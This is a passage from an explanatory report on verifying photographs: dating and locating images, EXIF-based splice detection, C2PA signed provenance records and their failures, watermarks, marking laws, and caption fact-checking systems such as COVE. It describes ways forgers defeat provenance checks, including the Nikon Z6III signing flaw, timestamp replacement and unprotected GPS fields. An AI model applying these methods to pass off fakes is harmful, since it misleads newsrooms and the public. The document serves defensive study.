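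Times need special treatment because December is next to January and 23:00 is close to 1:00. Shatwell and colleagues write the month and hour as fractions of a full cycle, θ and φ, so that each runs from 0 to 1 and starts again. The distance between two times is:

distance = √(min(|Δθ|, 1 − |Δθ|)² + min(|Δφ|, 1 − |Δφ|)²)

For 23:00 and 1:00 on the same date, |Δφ| is 22/24, but cyclical distance takes the shorter way around the clock, which is 2/24. Using it instead of ordinary distance reduced the average error from 1.53 to 1.40 months and from 2.74 to 2.72 hours.

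Those final errors, 1.40 months and 2.72 hours, come from webcams not used in training. Random guesses would be off by 3 months and 6 hours on average. Shatwell and colleagues also ran their own copy of Padilha and colleagues' network, which was off by 1.62 months and 3.61 hours even though it received the true location. Its older image encoder explains part of the gap. With a newer encoder, its time-of-day error fell to 2.98 hours.

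Knowing where a photograph was taken helps in estimating when it was taken. *GTPred* (2026), a benchmark for estimating both, notes that earlier methods depend heavily on location. *TIGeR* (2026) reports that supplying the location substantially improves its time estimates. This works well when only the time is in doubt, but a false location could produce a false time estimate.

Vision-language models are easier to use, since anyone can show one a photograph and ask when it was taken. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 1,455 photographs taken in 80 countries and showing few landmarks or signs. The table compares some of the models with geology and geography graduates, who received the same images without metadata.

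| | Time correct within an hour | Average error in time | Correct season | Correct country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.35% | 3 h 42 min | 47.17% | 62.00% |
| o4-mini | 23.91% | 4 h 4 min | 65.81% | 71.82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 22.19% | 4 h 3 min | 51.13% | 77.59% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B (thinking) | 33.74% | 3 h 58 min | 58.02% | 68.34% |
| Human experts | 57.89% | 1 h 36 min | 86.56% | 67.89% |

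All the models except GPT-5.2 recognised countries at least as well as the experts, but all four were much worse at estimating times. They often guessed common hours, such as 20:30 for night scenes, and confused sunrise with sunset. Even when sun or shadows provided the main clue, GPT-5-mini estimated the time to within an hour in less than 25% of cases. In a quarter of cases, the season it gave did not match the month.

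An estimate that is typically off by nearly four hours can't be used to detect a two-hour change to the recorded time. The shadow check is much more precise when it applies, so a model might be more useful for finding a suitable post and shadow than for guessing the hour. Newer models may do better.

The same models could expose a false location if the real place were far away. Gemini's guesses in thinking mode were typically about 890 km off, which is accurate enough to cast doubt on a picture from the wrong continent but not from the wrong town. Shatwell and colleagues' system placed 14.4% of photographs within 1 km of their true location in one test, but only 0.9% in a harder test. For a more exact check, an investigator needs a recognisable landmark or an earlier copy of the picture, perhaps from a news archive.

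### Camera settings and spliced pictures

Camera metadata can help expose an edited picture even after somebody has deleted the metadata from the file. A splice combines parts of two photographs, usually taken with different cameras or settings. Each part may keep subtle traces of its lens, noise and compression. In an unaltered photograph, the traces in every part should match the same camera and settings.

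*Fighting Fake News* (Huh et al., 2018) used EXIF fields to train a network to recognise these traces. The network compared pairs of patches, each 128 pixels square, taken from 400,000 Flickr photographs. For each of 80 EXIF fields, it estimated the probability that both patches had the same value. It also estimated whether the patches had undergone the same blurring, resizing and compression. A second, smaller network used all 83 estimates to judge whether the two patches came from the same photograph.

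To check a suspect picture, the system compares pairs of patches from all over it, with up to 25 patches along the longer side. A picture with 25 × 18 patches has about 100,000 pairs. If somebody has pasted in a car, the system should find the car's patches consistent with each other but not with the rest of the picture. It needs only the pixels for this check because it used the EXIF fields in training. The check took about 16 seconds per picture.

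Fields that affect the image were the most informative. The lens make was easy to recognise from a patch, but the exact date leaves no useful trace in the noise, so a picture with a completely false date can pass this check. Surprisingly, the most predictable field was the free-text comment, because manufacturers and photo-filter apps often insert standard text there.

Zheng and colleagues simplified the method. They joined 44 EXIF fields into a line of text and trained two networks, one for image patches and one for the text, to give matching embeddings to a patch and its own metadata. If f_i is the embedding of patch i, their score for the whole picture is:

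consistency = Σ_ij exp(f_i · f_j / τ)

where τ is a constant. The product f_i · f_j is high if the two patches seem to come from the same camera, so a low total suggests a splice.

Both papers measure detection by average precision, which is calculated from a ranking of the pictures from most to least suspicious. For each fake, it takes the share of fakes among the pictures ranked at or above it, and the score is the average of those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of fakes in the test set. The three test sets are Columbia, which has fairly simple splices; a harder set by Carvalho and colleagues; and Realistic Tampering, which includes edits other than splicing.

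| Method | Columbia | Carvalho | Realistic Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues, EXIF training | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Huh and colleagues, no EXIF | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Huh's EXIF method, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Zheng and colleagues, EXIF training | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Zheng and colleagues, no EXIF | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The simple splices were easy to detect. On the Carvalho set, the same method scored 0.87 in one paper and 0.61 in the other. Huh and colleagues divided the test sets in half to train a rival method, so the two teams may have tested different pictures, but a gap this large makes the higher score hard to rely on. On Realistic Tampering, every method scored close to what guessing would achieve, assuming about half the pictures were fake.

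The versions without EXIF learned only to recognise whether two patches came from the same photograph, and they did nearly as well in most tests. Most of the method's success evidently comes from comparing patches, and the camera fields add a modest improvement. Zheng and colleagues suggest that training without EXIF encourages a network to use the content of patches instead of camera traces. Their version without EXIF sometimes flagged objects only because they looked different from the background.

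Huh and colleagues report that their method can miss a small splice that falls between patches and may flag a blank white sky, which contains no camera traces. It also struggles when part of a photograph is copied elsewhere in the same photograph, since both parts come from the same camera. A forger could exploit this weakness by photographing the finished fake from a screen, which would give the whole picture the traces of one camera.

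An entirely generated picture may also be consistent throughout yet carry no traces of a real camera. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* trains a network to predict EXIF fields from genuine photographs, then uses what the network learned to recognise generated images. This kind of training may need frequent updates as cameras change. Zheng and colleagues warn that their Flickr photographs may not represent the cameras used elsewhere, and those photographs are now well over a decade old.

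### Place and date as clues to what a picture shows

If the recorded place and date are reliable, they can also improve recognition, because many animal species look alike but live in different regions or appear in different months. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona used these differences to help classify images in *Presence-only geographical priors for fine-grained image classification* (2019). "Presence-only" means that the training data record where people found a species, but not where they looked and failed to find it. Shatwell and colleagues describe later work, such as *CSP* by Mai and colleagues (2023), that likewise pairs an image network with a location network.

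Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two sources. For an image classifier that treats all species as equally common to begin with:

P(species | image, place, date) ∝ P(species | image) × P(species | place, date)

Suppose a blurred photograph from Colorado shows a bird of prey. From the image alone, a classifier assigns a 60% probability to the common buzzard, a European species, and 40% to the red-tailed hawk, an American one. If hawks outnumber buzzards in Colorado by 999 to 1, the odds become 40 × 999 to 60 × 1, or 666 to 1 in favour of the hawk.

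The formula assumes that the image and the location provide independent evidence about the species. This is only approximately true, because the classifier may already have used the background. If snow in the picture has led the classifier to favour an Arctic species, adding an Arctic location counts some of the same evidence twice. A separate location network at least lets a user see how the location affects the result, and switch the network off if the metadata seem doubtful.

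The same numbers can flag an unlikely label. If a sharp photograph makes the image classifier 99% sure that the bird is a buzzard, the formula still favours the hawk by about 10 to 1. But it takes the location for granted. Suppose that 1% of photographs have a wrong location and, for simplicity, that all of these come from places with buzzards and no red-tailed hawks:

| Explanation | Probability before considering the image | Relative fit with the image | Probability afterwards |
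|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, correct location | 98.9% | 1 | 47.6% |
| Buzzard, correct location | 0.1% | 99 | 4.7% |
| Buzzard, wrong location | 1.0% | 99 | 47.7% |

A false location is now as likely as a hawk misidentified as a buzzard. A system that reported only "hawk, 91%" would hide the conflict, and someone could mislead it by editing the GPS fields without changing the image itself. It would be safer to report both the image's label and that label's low probability at the recorded place. This would also keep the correct label for the occasional buzzard that has escaped from a falconer, which a system that automatically corrected unlikely labels would record as a hawk.

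## Signed records of an image's origin

A signed record can hold the same information as EXIF fields, but a program can detect whether the record or the picture has changed since signing. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded in 2021. The records are known publicly as Content Credentials.

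### How a device makes a record

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera makes the record in five steps:

1. It lists its assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time of capture.
2. It calculates a hash of the image data, a number that depends on every bit of that data, and adds the hash to the assertions.
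3. It puts the hashes of all the assertions into a short document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key.
5. It stores the assertions, claim and signature in the file as a unit called a manifest.

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel unpredictably changes about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, and trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The hash therefore ties the record to one exact picture. The record sits inside the file, so the hash has to skip the bytes that hold it, and C2PA lets the signer skip other bytes too.

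A signature depends on two mathematically linked keys. The camera keeps the private key secret, and anyone can have the public key:

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

valid or invalid = Verify(public key, claim, signature)

Nobody can make a signature that passes the second test without the private key, and a signature copied from one claim fails when attached to any other.

The public key doesn't reveal who owns it, so the camera attaches a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certification authority of who or what the key belongs to. Because anyone could set up an authority, each validator (a program that checks records) needs a trust list of the authorities it accepts. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, makes the signer's identity the basis for deciding whether to trust a record.

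Certificates expire, so a validator needs to know whether a signature was made before its certificate expired. A time-stamping authority can provide this information by signing a hash of the signature together with the current time. According to the specification, a validator can then keep checking the signature indefinitely.

If the photographer crops the picture, the editing program adds a second manifest that records the crop, contains a hash of the new version and refers to the first manifest, which stays in the file. The validator can still check the first signature, but it can't recalculate the first hash without the uncropped picture, so it has to rely on the editing program for the link between the two versions. C2PA recommends adding manifests only at significant events, such as exporting a finished picture, because signing takes work and a shorter history is easier to validate.

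### Three copies of a photograph

Suppose a newsroom receives three copies of the original picture. The first is intact, the second has one changed pixel, and the third has had its record removed.

| Step | Intact copy | One pixel changed | Record removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a manifest | Found | Found | Not found |
| Check the signature on the claim | Valid | Valid | – |
| Look up the certificate's issuer | On the trust list | On the trust list | – |
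| Hash the picture and compare | Match | No match | – |
| Result | Unchanged since signing | Changed since signing | No conclusion |

The signature on the second copy is still valid because it covers the claim, which has not changed. The validator detects the change to the picture only when it hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the record. A forger could replace the stored hash with the new one, but this would change the claim and invalidate the signature. The forger could also sign a new record with another key, but that record would name a different signer and would pass only if a trusted authority had certified the key.

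A mismatch between an image and its signed manifest doesn't show what changed or why. The result is the same whether someone swaps a face, someone alters one pixel, or a website compresses the picture again without adding its own manifest.

### What a valid record proves

If the key is safe and the validator works, a valid record proves who signed it and that the protected data hasn't changed since. Everything else depends on an honest signer and a working signing device. *Media Integrity and Authentication* notes that a valid record can still contain inaccurate assertions, especially if it comes from a device whose owner can replace the software. Canon (2026) has built a C2PA system for newsrooms that adds trusted timestamps, but the capture time still comes from the camera's clock, which Canon doesn't guarantee is accurate.

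The record can also be accurate when the scene is misleading. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of a staged event or of a fake picture on a screen. A false caption doesn't affect the record either, so the photograph of a Singapore resort described as a Kenyan hotel would still validate. If the record included a location, anyone who checked it could see that the caption was false.

heise's *Photo news* argues that photographing a screen isn't enough to defeat the system, because viewers can also consider who took the picture and where. A picture of the US president from a well-known agency photographer at the White House is more credible than one from a stranger in a village. That is a sensible way to use a record, but it works only if the viewer already knows something about the signer.

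### Why a missing record is weak evidence

A screenshot doesn't keep the original image's signed record, some social networks delete records on upload, and most cameras and phones in use don't create them. A missing record is therefore about as common among accurate images as among misleading ones.

If 2% of honest pictures and 0.1% of misleading ones reach the viewer with a valid record, the likelihood ratio of a missing record is 99.9 / 98, or about 1.02, so a missing record hardly changes the odds that a picture is misleading. If 90% of honest pictures and 5% of misleading ones had records, the ratio would be 95 / 10, or 9.5. Even then, if 1% of all pictures were misleading, only about 9% of those without a record would be misleading.

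*Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that people may grow suspicious of unsigned pictures as signed ones become common. That could discredit genuine footage of human rights abuses filmed by people without a signing camera.

### The Nikon Z6III

In August 2025, the Z6III became the first camera to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, a C2PA signing service that Nikon aimed mainly at media organisations and creators. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack got his Z6III to sign a picture taken by a different camera. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, as reported in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Later that month, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

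Horshack used a camera function that accepted image data from elsewhere. The camera signed the result as if its own sensor had captured it, so the signature was valid but the record of the image's origin was false. This didn't require breaking the hash or the signature.

Nikon could not undo the damage alone, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains. Suspending the service stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued. It told customers in an email, printed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, that their pictures' credentials were no longer proof of origin. But the usual validators kept accepting the pictures because they didn't check for revoked certificates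 by default. When Horshack forced them to check, they correctly rejected his pictures.

The problem persisted into 2026. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested a picture that Horshack's camera had falsely signed. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, another called Verifieddit reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. (They date the revocation to November 2025 and their test to more than six months later, which can't be right for a paper from April 2026. Nikon's email from September fits better.)

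C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. It permits only online queries about a particular certificate, which can reveal whose pictures someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that having the validator download a list of all revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids this.

*Photo news* suggests that the flaw led to few fake pictures because hardly anyone was using the system yet. That seems likely, but a newsroom that relied on the Z6III would have received no warning from its validator.

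Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6III in October 2026. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists changes to remote control, lenses, exposure and autofocus, but none to signing. The firmware notes alone don't show whether the signing service is still suspended, because Nikon has promised to announce the service's return on its cloud website.

### Weaknesses in the standard

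The Nikon flaw was in one camera, but Golaszewski and colleagues found problems in the C2PA specification too.

The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. The researchers could therefore replace it, and validators showed the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement timestamp from one would make a picture look newer than it is, which would help someone pass off an old photograph as recent.

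Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location unprotected, storing it among the bytes that the hash skips so that owners could remove it later for privacy. The researchers inserted a false location, and a validator displayed it with no sign of tampering. A program that compared the picture with this supposedly signed location would be using a field that anyone could edit.

Signed records of an image's origin can expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

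C2PA certifies products that follow its specification, but Golaszewski and colleagues report that it relies largely on manufacturers' statements about their own products and doesn't examine the source code.

The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. This is good advice for a member of the public who has a file from an unknown source and uses the first validator they find. It seems too strict for a picture desk that receives files directly from its own photographers, checks for revoked certificates and treats the record as one piece of evidence among several.

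### Watermarks and fingerprints

Since anyone can remove a record, *Media Integrity and Authentication* considers two other methods that might help recover it.

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels themselves. It can hold a reference number that points to a copy of the record on a server. In a simple version, the program adds or subtracts α from the brightness of each pixel i according to a secret pattern w_i, whose values are +1 or −1. A detector then calculates:

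score = (1/N) Σ_i w_i x_i

where N is the number of pixels and x_i is the brightness of pixel i relative to the average. Without the watermark, the score should be close to 0, and with it, close to α. If α is 1 and brightness typically varies by 50, the random error in a picture of a million pixels is about 50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05. The watermark then stands out by 20 times the error. In a crop of 10,000 pixels, the error is 0.5 and the watermark stands out by only twice that, so the detector will sometimes get it wrong.

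Modern watermarks are more sophisticated, but detection is still probabilistic. A skilled attacker can remove a watermark or sometimes copy it to another picture. A public detector is also easier to attack, because an attacker can keep changing a picture until the detector produces the result they want.

A fingerprint, or soft hash, is computed from a picture without changing it. A simple one shrinks the picture to 8 × 8 cells and records whether each is brighter than average, giving 64 bits to store in a database. A compressed copy might differ from the original by 2 or 3 bits, while an unrelated picture would differ by about 32. This tolerance lets fingerprints find altered copies, but changing a small, important detail, such as the badge on a uniform, might not change any bits. Unrelated pictures sometimes match too, so a person should review the results.

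### Sixty combinations

The Microsoft researchers worked out what a validator might find if a company used all three methods on the same picture. The attached record can be missing, present with a matching hash, or present with a wrong one. The watermark and the fingerprint each have five possible results, including a failed lookup. The researchers listed 60 combinations and decided how much confidence each deserved.

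| Attached record | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present, hash matches | 16 | 16 |
| Present, hash doesn't match | 22 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |

A picture can reach high confidence if its attached record validates, or if its watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the picture. The second way accounts for the four cases in the lower rows. A fingerprint match is never enough by itself, and the researchers recommend keeping such results for forensic specialists.

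The table lists logical possibilities and has no measured error rates, so the proportion of 20 in 60 isn't a success rate. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* nevertheless describes the combinations as if the team had tested their performance. Some combinations are also much more common than others. Until more people use C2PA, most files will have no record, watermark or fingerprint match.

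The watermark is only a partial remedy because it can survive compression but the hash can't. The watermark therefore leads to high confidence only if somebody has removed the record and left the picture otherwise identical. A screenshot, or a copy that a social network has resized, would get a low-confidence result even if the watermark was perfectly clear.

Signed records are most reliable when an AI company labels its own pictures as AI-generated, and less reliable when a photographer tries to prove that a picture is real. In the researchers' analysis, an AI service creates and signs its pictures in a secure data centre, where users can't interfere. The researchers conclude that conventional offline cameras can't provide high confidence and need secure hardware to protect the keys and the signing process. Phones offer more protection than PCs because Android and iOS can detect some tampering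 with the system.

### Making real pictures look fake

An attacker can discredit a real photograph without breaking any of this technology. Suppose the attacker uses an AI tool to remove a speck from the sky in a photograph of a protest. The tool adds an accurate record that AI modified part of the picture. If a website shortens this to "AI", viewers may dismiss the whole scene as fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication* calls this a reversal attack. It recommends that validators show the original picture and mark the edited area, so people can judge whether the change matters.

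Attackers can also try to make a fake look real, for example by signing it with a certificate stolen from a genuine device. The validator can catch this only if someone has reported the theft and the validator checks for such reports. The Nikon case shows that we can't assume either.

Platforms also display records inconsistently. In February 2026, the Microsoft researchers compared how several of them handled a signed AI image. LinkedIn showed the Content Credentials icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the AI label came from the user's own declaration, which someone trying to deceive would presumably not make.

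Microsoft deserves credit for being frank about C2PA's weaknesses, since it has an interest in C2PA's success. But according to The Decoder, it hasn't committed to following the study's recommendations in its own products. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at UC Berkeley who did not work on the study, thinks industry-wide adoption would make it much harder to deceive the public but would not stop skilled attackers or governments. The researchers considered 14 kinds of harm, from blackmail to disinformation, and for some they expected little benefit from any of the three methods.

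### Cameras, newsrooms and delivery in 2026

Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates support Content Credentials. This figure shows wide interest among organisations, but it doesn't measure how many images reach viewers with a record intact.

Google's Pixel 10 phones can sign pictures, as can several professional cameras, including the Leica M11-P and Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. Canon began introducing its newsroom system in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026. Reuters tested the two Canon cameras and found that they generated records reliably. The announcement of the system doesn't mention any attempts to fool the cameras, and such an attempt succeeded against Nikon's Z6III.

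Sony first offered its verification service to news organisations, then opened it to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. The service checks whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject, to detect pictures taken of a screen. It is also meant to protect records from deletion by social networks. Photographers need a signing licence, which costs $24.99 a year in the United States, and a separate subscription, which has a free version. Canon also charges for activation. These costs are another reason an honest photographer might have no record.

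The Associated Press has worked with Sony, and Agence France-Presse with Nikon. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* raises the concern that such separate partnerships will split the market. A shared list of publishers would help. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes a list of verified news publishers that the International Press Telecommunications Council has made for use with C2PA. A validator could use it to distinguish a broadcaster's signature from that of an unknown website with a similar name.

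After a newsroom publishes a picture, websites and delivery networks often resize it for different screens, so it no longer matches the hash in its signed record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests that platforms add their own manifest when they transform a picture and let users download the full history.

### Marking laws

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible. California's AI Transparency Act goes further and also covers platforms and cameras. *Media Integrity and Authentication* gives these start dates, as the laws stood in January 2026:

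| Start date | Law | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of generative AI | Mark output in a machine-readable form |
| August 2026 | California | Providers of generative AI | Offer a visible label, add a hidden one and provide a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect, keep and display standard provenance data |
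| January 2027 | California | Platforms that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required marks |
| January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Give users the option to add provenance data |

California was still amending its law at the time, and either timetable may have changed since.

The California duty on large platforms could matter most for checking images, because many records now disappear on those platforms. But the Microsoft researchers find two problems in the law. It requires AI labels to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, yet novices can remove visible labels and experts can remove hidden ones. It also requires platforms to display data that follow any widely adopted standard, which might include EXIF and IPTC fields that a forger has edited.

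### Records as input for vision models

Most of the Microsoft study's recommendations concern what a person sees on a screen, and the study doesn't describe a vision model that uses the signed record to interpret the picture. Padilha and colleagues, among others, trained networks on times, places and camera settings, but this metadata was unsigned, so their results don't show how much a signature would help.

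A vision model usually can't use the signed record directly, because software decodes and resizes the image before the model receives it. The system would have to validate the original file first and then pass the result to the model. Ordinary code should do the validation, because a language model can't calculate hashes reliably. The result should also specify which fields the signature covers, since a signed capture time deserves more weight than an unprotected GPS location in the same file.

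With that information, a species classifier could rely more on a signed location than on one someone typed in. A car would benefit less, because signing each frame could reveal tampering between the camera and the computer, but not stickers on a stop sign.

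## Checking an image against its caption and outside sources

On 9 July 2018, the Geospatial Information Authority of Japan took aerial photographs of floods in Mabi, part of the city of Kurashiki. A Wikimedia Commons contributor later joined the photographs into one picture. *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) gives this picture the deliberately false caption "This photo shows the 2025 flood in City A."

As with other out-of-context images, forensic analysis of the pixels can't reveal the error, because the result is the same whether the caption is "Mabi, 2018" or "City A, 2025". A splice detector might find where the photographs join, but it would do so under the true caption too, and sun and shadow checks don't depend on the year. A system has to compare the caption with the content of the picture, or with what others have published about the picture.

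### Scoring the match between image and caption

The first approach uses only the picture and the caption. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, can score how well they match by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A caption about a wedding would score badly with the Mabi picture, but almost any caption about a flood would score well. Brown water around rooftops is about as likely in a picture of one flood as of another, so a high score shows that the picture and caption share a topic but doesn't confirm the caption's date or place.

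CLIP is very good at catching crude mismatches. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, found that it picked the right news photograph for a caption from among five in 97.39% of cases when the other four were random. They therefore built a harder dataset from the photographs and captions of four news organisations (the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post). For each caption, they found a wrong photograph in one of four ways:

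- the photograph that best matched the caption according to CLIP;
- the photograph whose own caption was most similar;
- a photograph of the same person in a different setting;
- a photograph of a similar scene at a different event.

The two photographs had to be at least 30 days apart, and their captions could not share any names, except in the third group. Luo and colleagues then filtered the pairs so that in half of them the wrong photograph matched the caption at least as well as the right one. An unmodified CLIP choosing between the two would therefore be right exactly 50% of the time.

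They trained CLIP further on these pairs and tested it on a mixture of all four kinds. They also asked people to judge 200 of the pairs without a search engine, with five people judging each pair. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the other columns.

| | False pairs flagged | Accurate pairs flagged | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on the mixture | 50.4% | 29.9% | 60.2% | 1.7 |
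| CLIP trained on all available pairs | 56.5% | 24.3% | 66.1% | 2.3 |
| People | 35.0% | 3.8% | 65.6% | 9.2 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that CLIP essentially matched human performance in accuracy. However, a person's flag was much stronger evidence that a caption was false, because people rarely flagged accurate pairs. If 10% of captions were false, about half of people's flags would be correct, compared with a fifth of the model's.

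People missed most of the false pairs. In 31 of the 100, none of the five judges gave the right answer. They were right 76.0% of the time when they felt no need for a search engine and 58.9% when they wanted one.

### Shortcuts in the test sets

Datasets like this can contain shortcuts. Some earlier ones contain false captions made by swapping names, which can produce odd combinations that a model can recognise without the picture. On one such dataset, TamperedNews, Luo and colleagues trained a text-only model on only the names. It scored 90% on one task and 96% on another, compared with 93% and 76% for a system that also used images. In NewsCLIPpings, each caption appears once with the right picture and once with a wrong one, so no text-only model can beat 50%. A model that received only the pictures scored 52.9% on the mixture.

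In *COSMOS* (2021), the system instead receives an image with captions from two news sources and has to decide whether the captions are consistent. This resembles the work of a fact-checker who has already found an earlier copy of a picture. "Floods in Mabi, 2018" and "Floods in City A, 2025" can't both be correct captions of the same picture. Captions can also differ without conflicting, for example if one names the town and the other describes the rescue.

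In 2022, Abdelnabi and colleagues added web evidence to the NewsCLIPpings mixture. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) describes this evidence as including captions found by searching the web with the picture, and pictures found by searching with the caption. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but the evidence created a new shortcut. Because the pictures came from news sites, a search often returns the original article with the true caption, word for word. A system can then do well by comparing the wording of the given caption with that of the retrieved one, without working out what happened in the picture. This shortcut is less reliable on social media, where people who share a genuine photograph seldom copy the newspaper's caption exactly.

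*COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) tested three systems that use web evidence on two datasets, NewsCLIPpings and a set of real cases called 5Pils-OOC. 5Pils-OOC has 624 images from three fact-checking organisations, mostly from India and East Africa, each with one false and one accurate caption, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. RED-DOT's accuracy fell from 90.3% on NewsCLIPpings to 46.8% on 5Pils-OOC, AITR's from 93.5% to 52.6%, and SNIFFER's from 88.4% to 56.3%.

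The drop is partly because the web pages about the real cases were in more languages and few had captions, so the systems received page titles instead. But RED-DOT and AITR also called the caption false whenever the search had returned some text. Tonglet and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems rely on shallow rules that work only on NewsCLIPpings. They cite work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which simple classifiers, such as random forests, matched the best systems on that dataset.

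### From the picture to a verdict

A sounder procedure is to establish where the picture came from before judging the caption. Tonglet and colleagues' COVE system works this way.

The check starts with a reverse image search, which takes a picture instead of words and returns web pages that contain the same picture or part of it. COVE also searches for images using the caption, and uses CLIP to check that the results are the same picture. For the Mabi picture, a successful search would return the Wikimedia Commons page. Suppose it also returns three posts with the 2025 caption and a news report about a flood in City A.

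Next, the system should filter these results. The news report may be accurate, but it doesn't contain the picture, so it isn't evidence of where the picture came from. The three posts might be copies of one another. Suppose a post linking the picture to City A is four times as likely if the link is true as if it is false. Three independent posts would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but three copies of one post would multiply them by only 4. COVE doesn't filter out unreliable sites. When Tonglet and colleagues kept only sites from a hand-made list, performance fell slightly, presumably because the list excluded useful pages too.

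The third step extracts the facts. COVE prompts a language model, Llama 3, for seven items: the picture's source, date, location and motivation, and the people, things and event it shows. If the evidence doesn't contain an answer, the model should output "Unknown". COVE then tries to fill in a missing date or place from the other items. If the evidence showed only that the picture was of a flood in Mabi, COVE could look up the date of that flood on Wikipedia. This step more than doubled COVE's date score on the real cases, but only from 3.3% to 7.0%. It can also produce the wrong date, because a town may flood more than once.

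The system can now compare the record with the caption:

| | Caption | Wikimedia Commons record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Flood | Flood | Agrees |
| Place | City A | Mabi, Kurashiki | Contradicts |
| Date | 2025 | 9 July 2018 | Contradicts |

Dates are especially useful because a picture can't be newer than its oldest copy. If a caption dates a picture to 2025, a genuine copy from 2018 is enough to disprove that date, but a copy from 2025 wouldn't confirm it, since the picture could be much older.

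The last step is to accept the caption, reject it, or abstain. One clear contradiction on an important point is enough to reject it, but accepting it requires evidence for every important point. Without the Wikimedia page, the remaining results would neither confirm nor refute the caption, so the right response would be to abstain.

### How well COVE recovers the context

COVE was the most accurate of the systems that Tonglet and colleagues compared on the real cases. Its final step can use either Llama 3 or DeBERTaV3, a smaller model that they trained on NewsCLIPpings. The likelihood ratios are again calculated from the published rates.

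| System | False captions flagged | Accurate captions flagged | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 50.8% | 57.2% | 46.8% | 0.9 |
| AITR | 23.9% | 18.6% | 52.6% | 1.3 |
| SNIFFER | 26.1% | 13.6% | 56.3% | 1.9 |
| COVE with DeBERTaV3 | 65.9% | 52.4% | 56.7% | 1.3 |
| COVE with Llama 3 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 1.2 |
| COVE with Llama 3, given the true context | 92.1% | 0.3% | 95.9% | about 300 |

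With Llama 3, COVE caught five in six false captions, but it also flagged two-thirds of the accurate ones, so its flags are very weak evidence that a caption is false. SNIFFER missed far more false captions, but its flags were somewhat better evidence. None of these systems is ready to label posts without a person checking. Tonglet and colleagues recommend COVE only as an assistant to a human fact-checker.

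The last row suggests that finding the context is the hard part. When Llama 3 received the true date, place and other facts, it judged nearly all the captions correctly, though the test was made easier because GPT-4 had written the accurate captions from those same facts. An analysis of COVE's errors also suggests this. On the real cases, 57.1% of errors came from wrong context items, 36.9% from missing ones and 1.2% from faulty reasoning about correct items. A third of all errors came from irrelevant Wikipedia entries that CLIP had linked to the pictures. CLIP made this mistake far more often for African and South Asian scenes than for Western ones.

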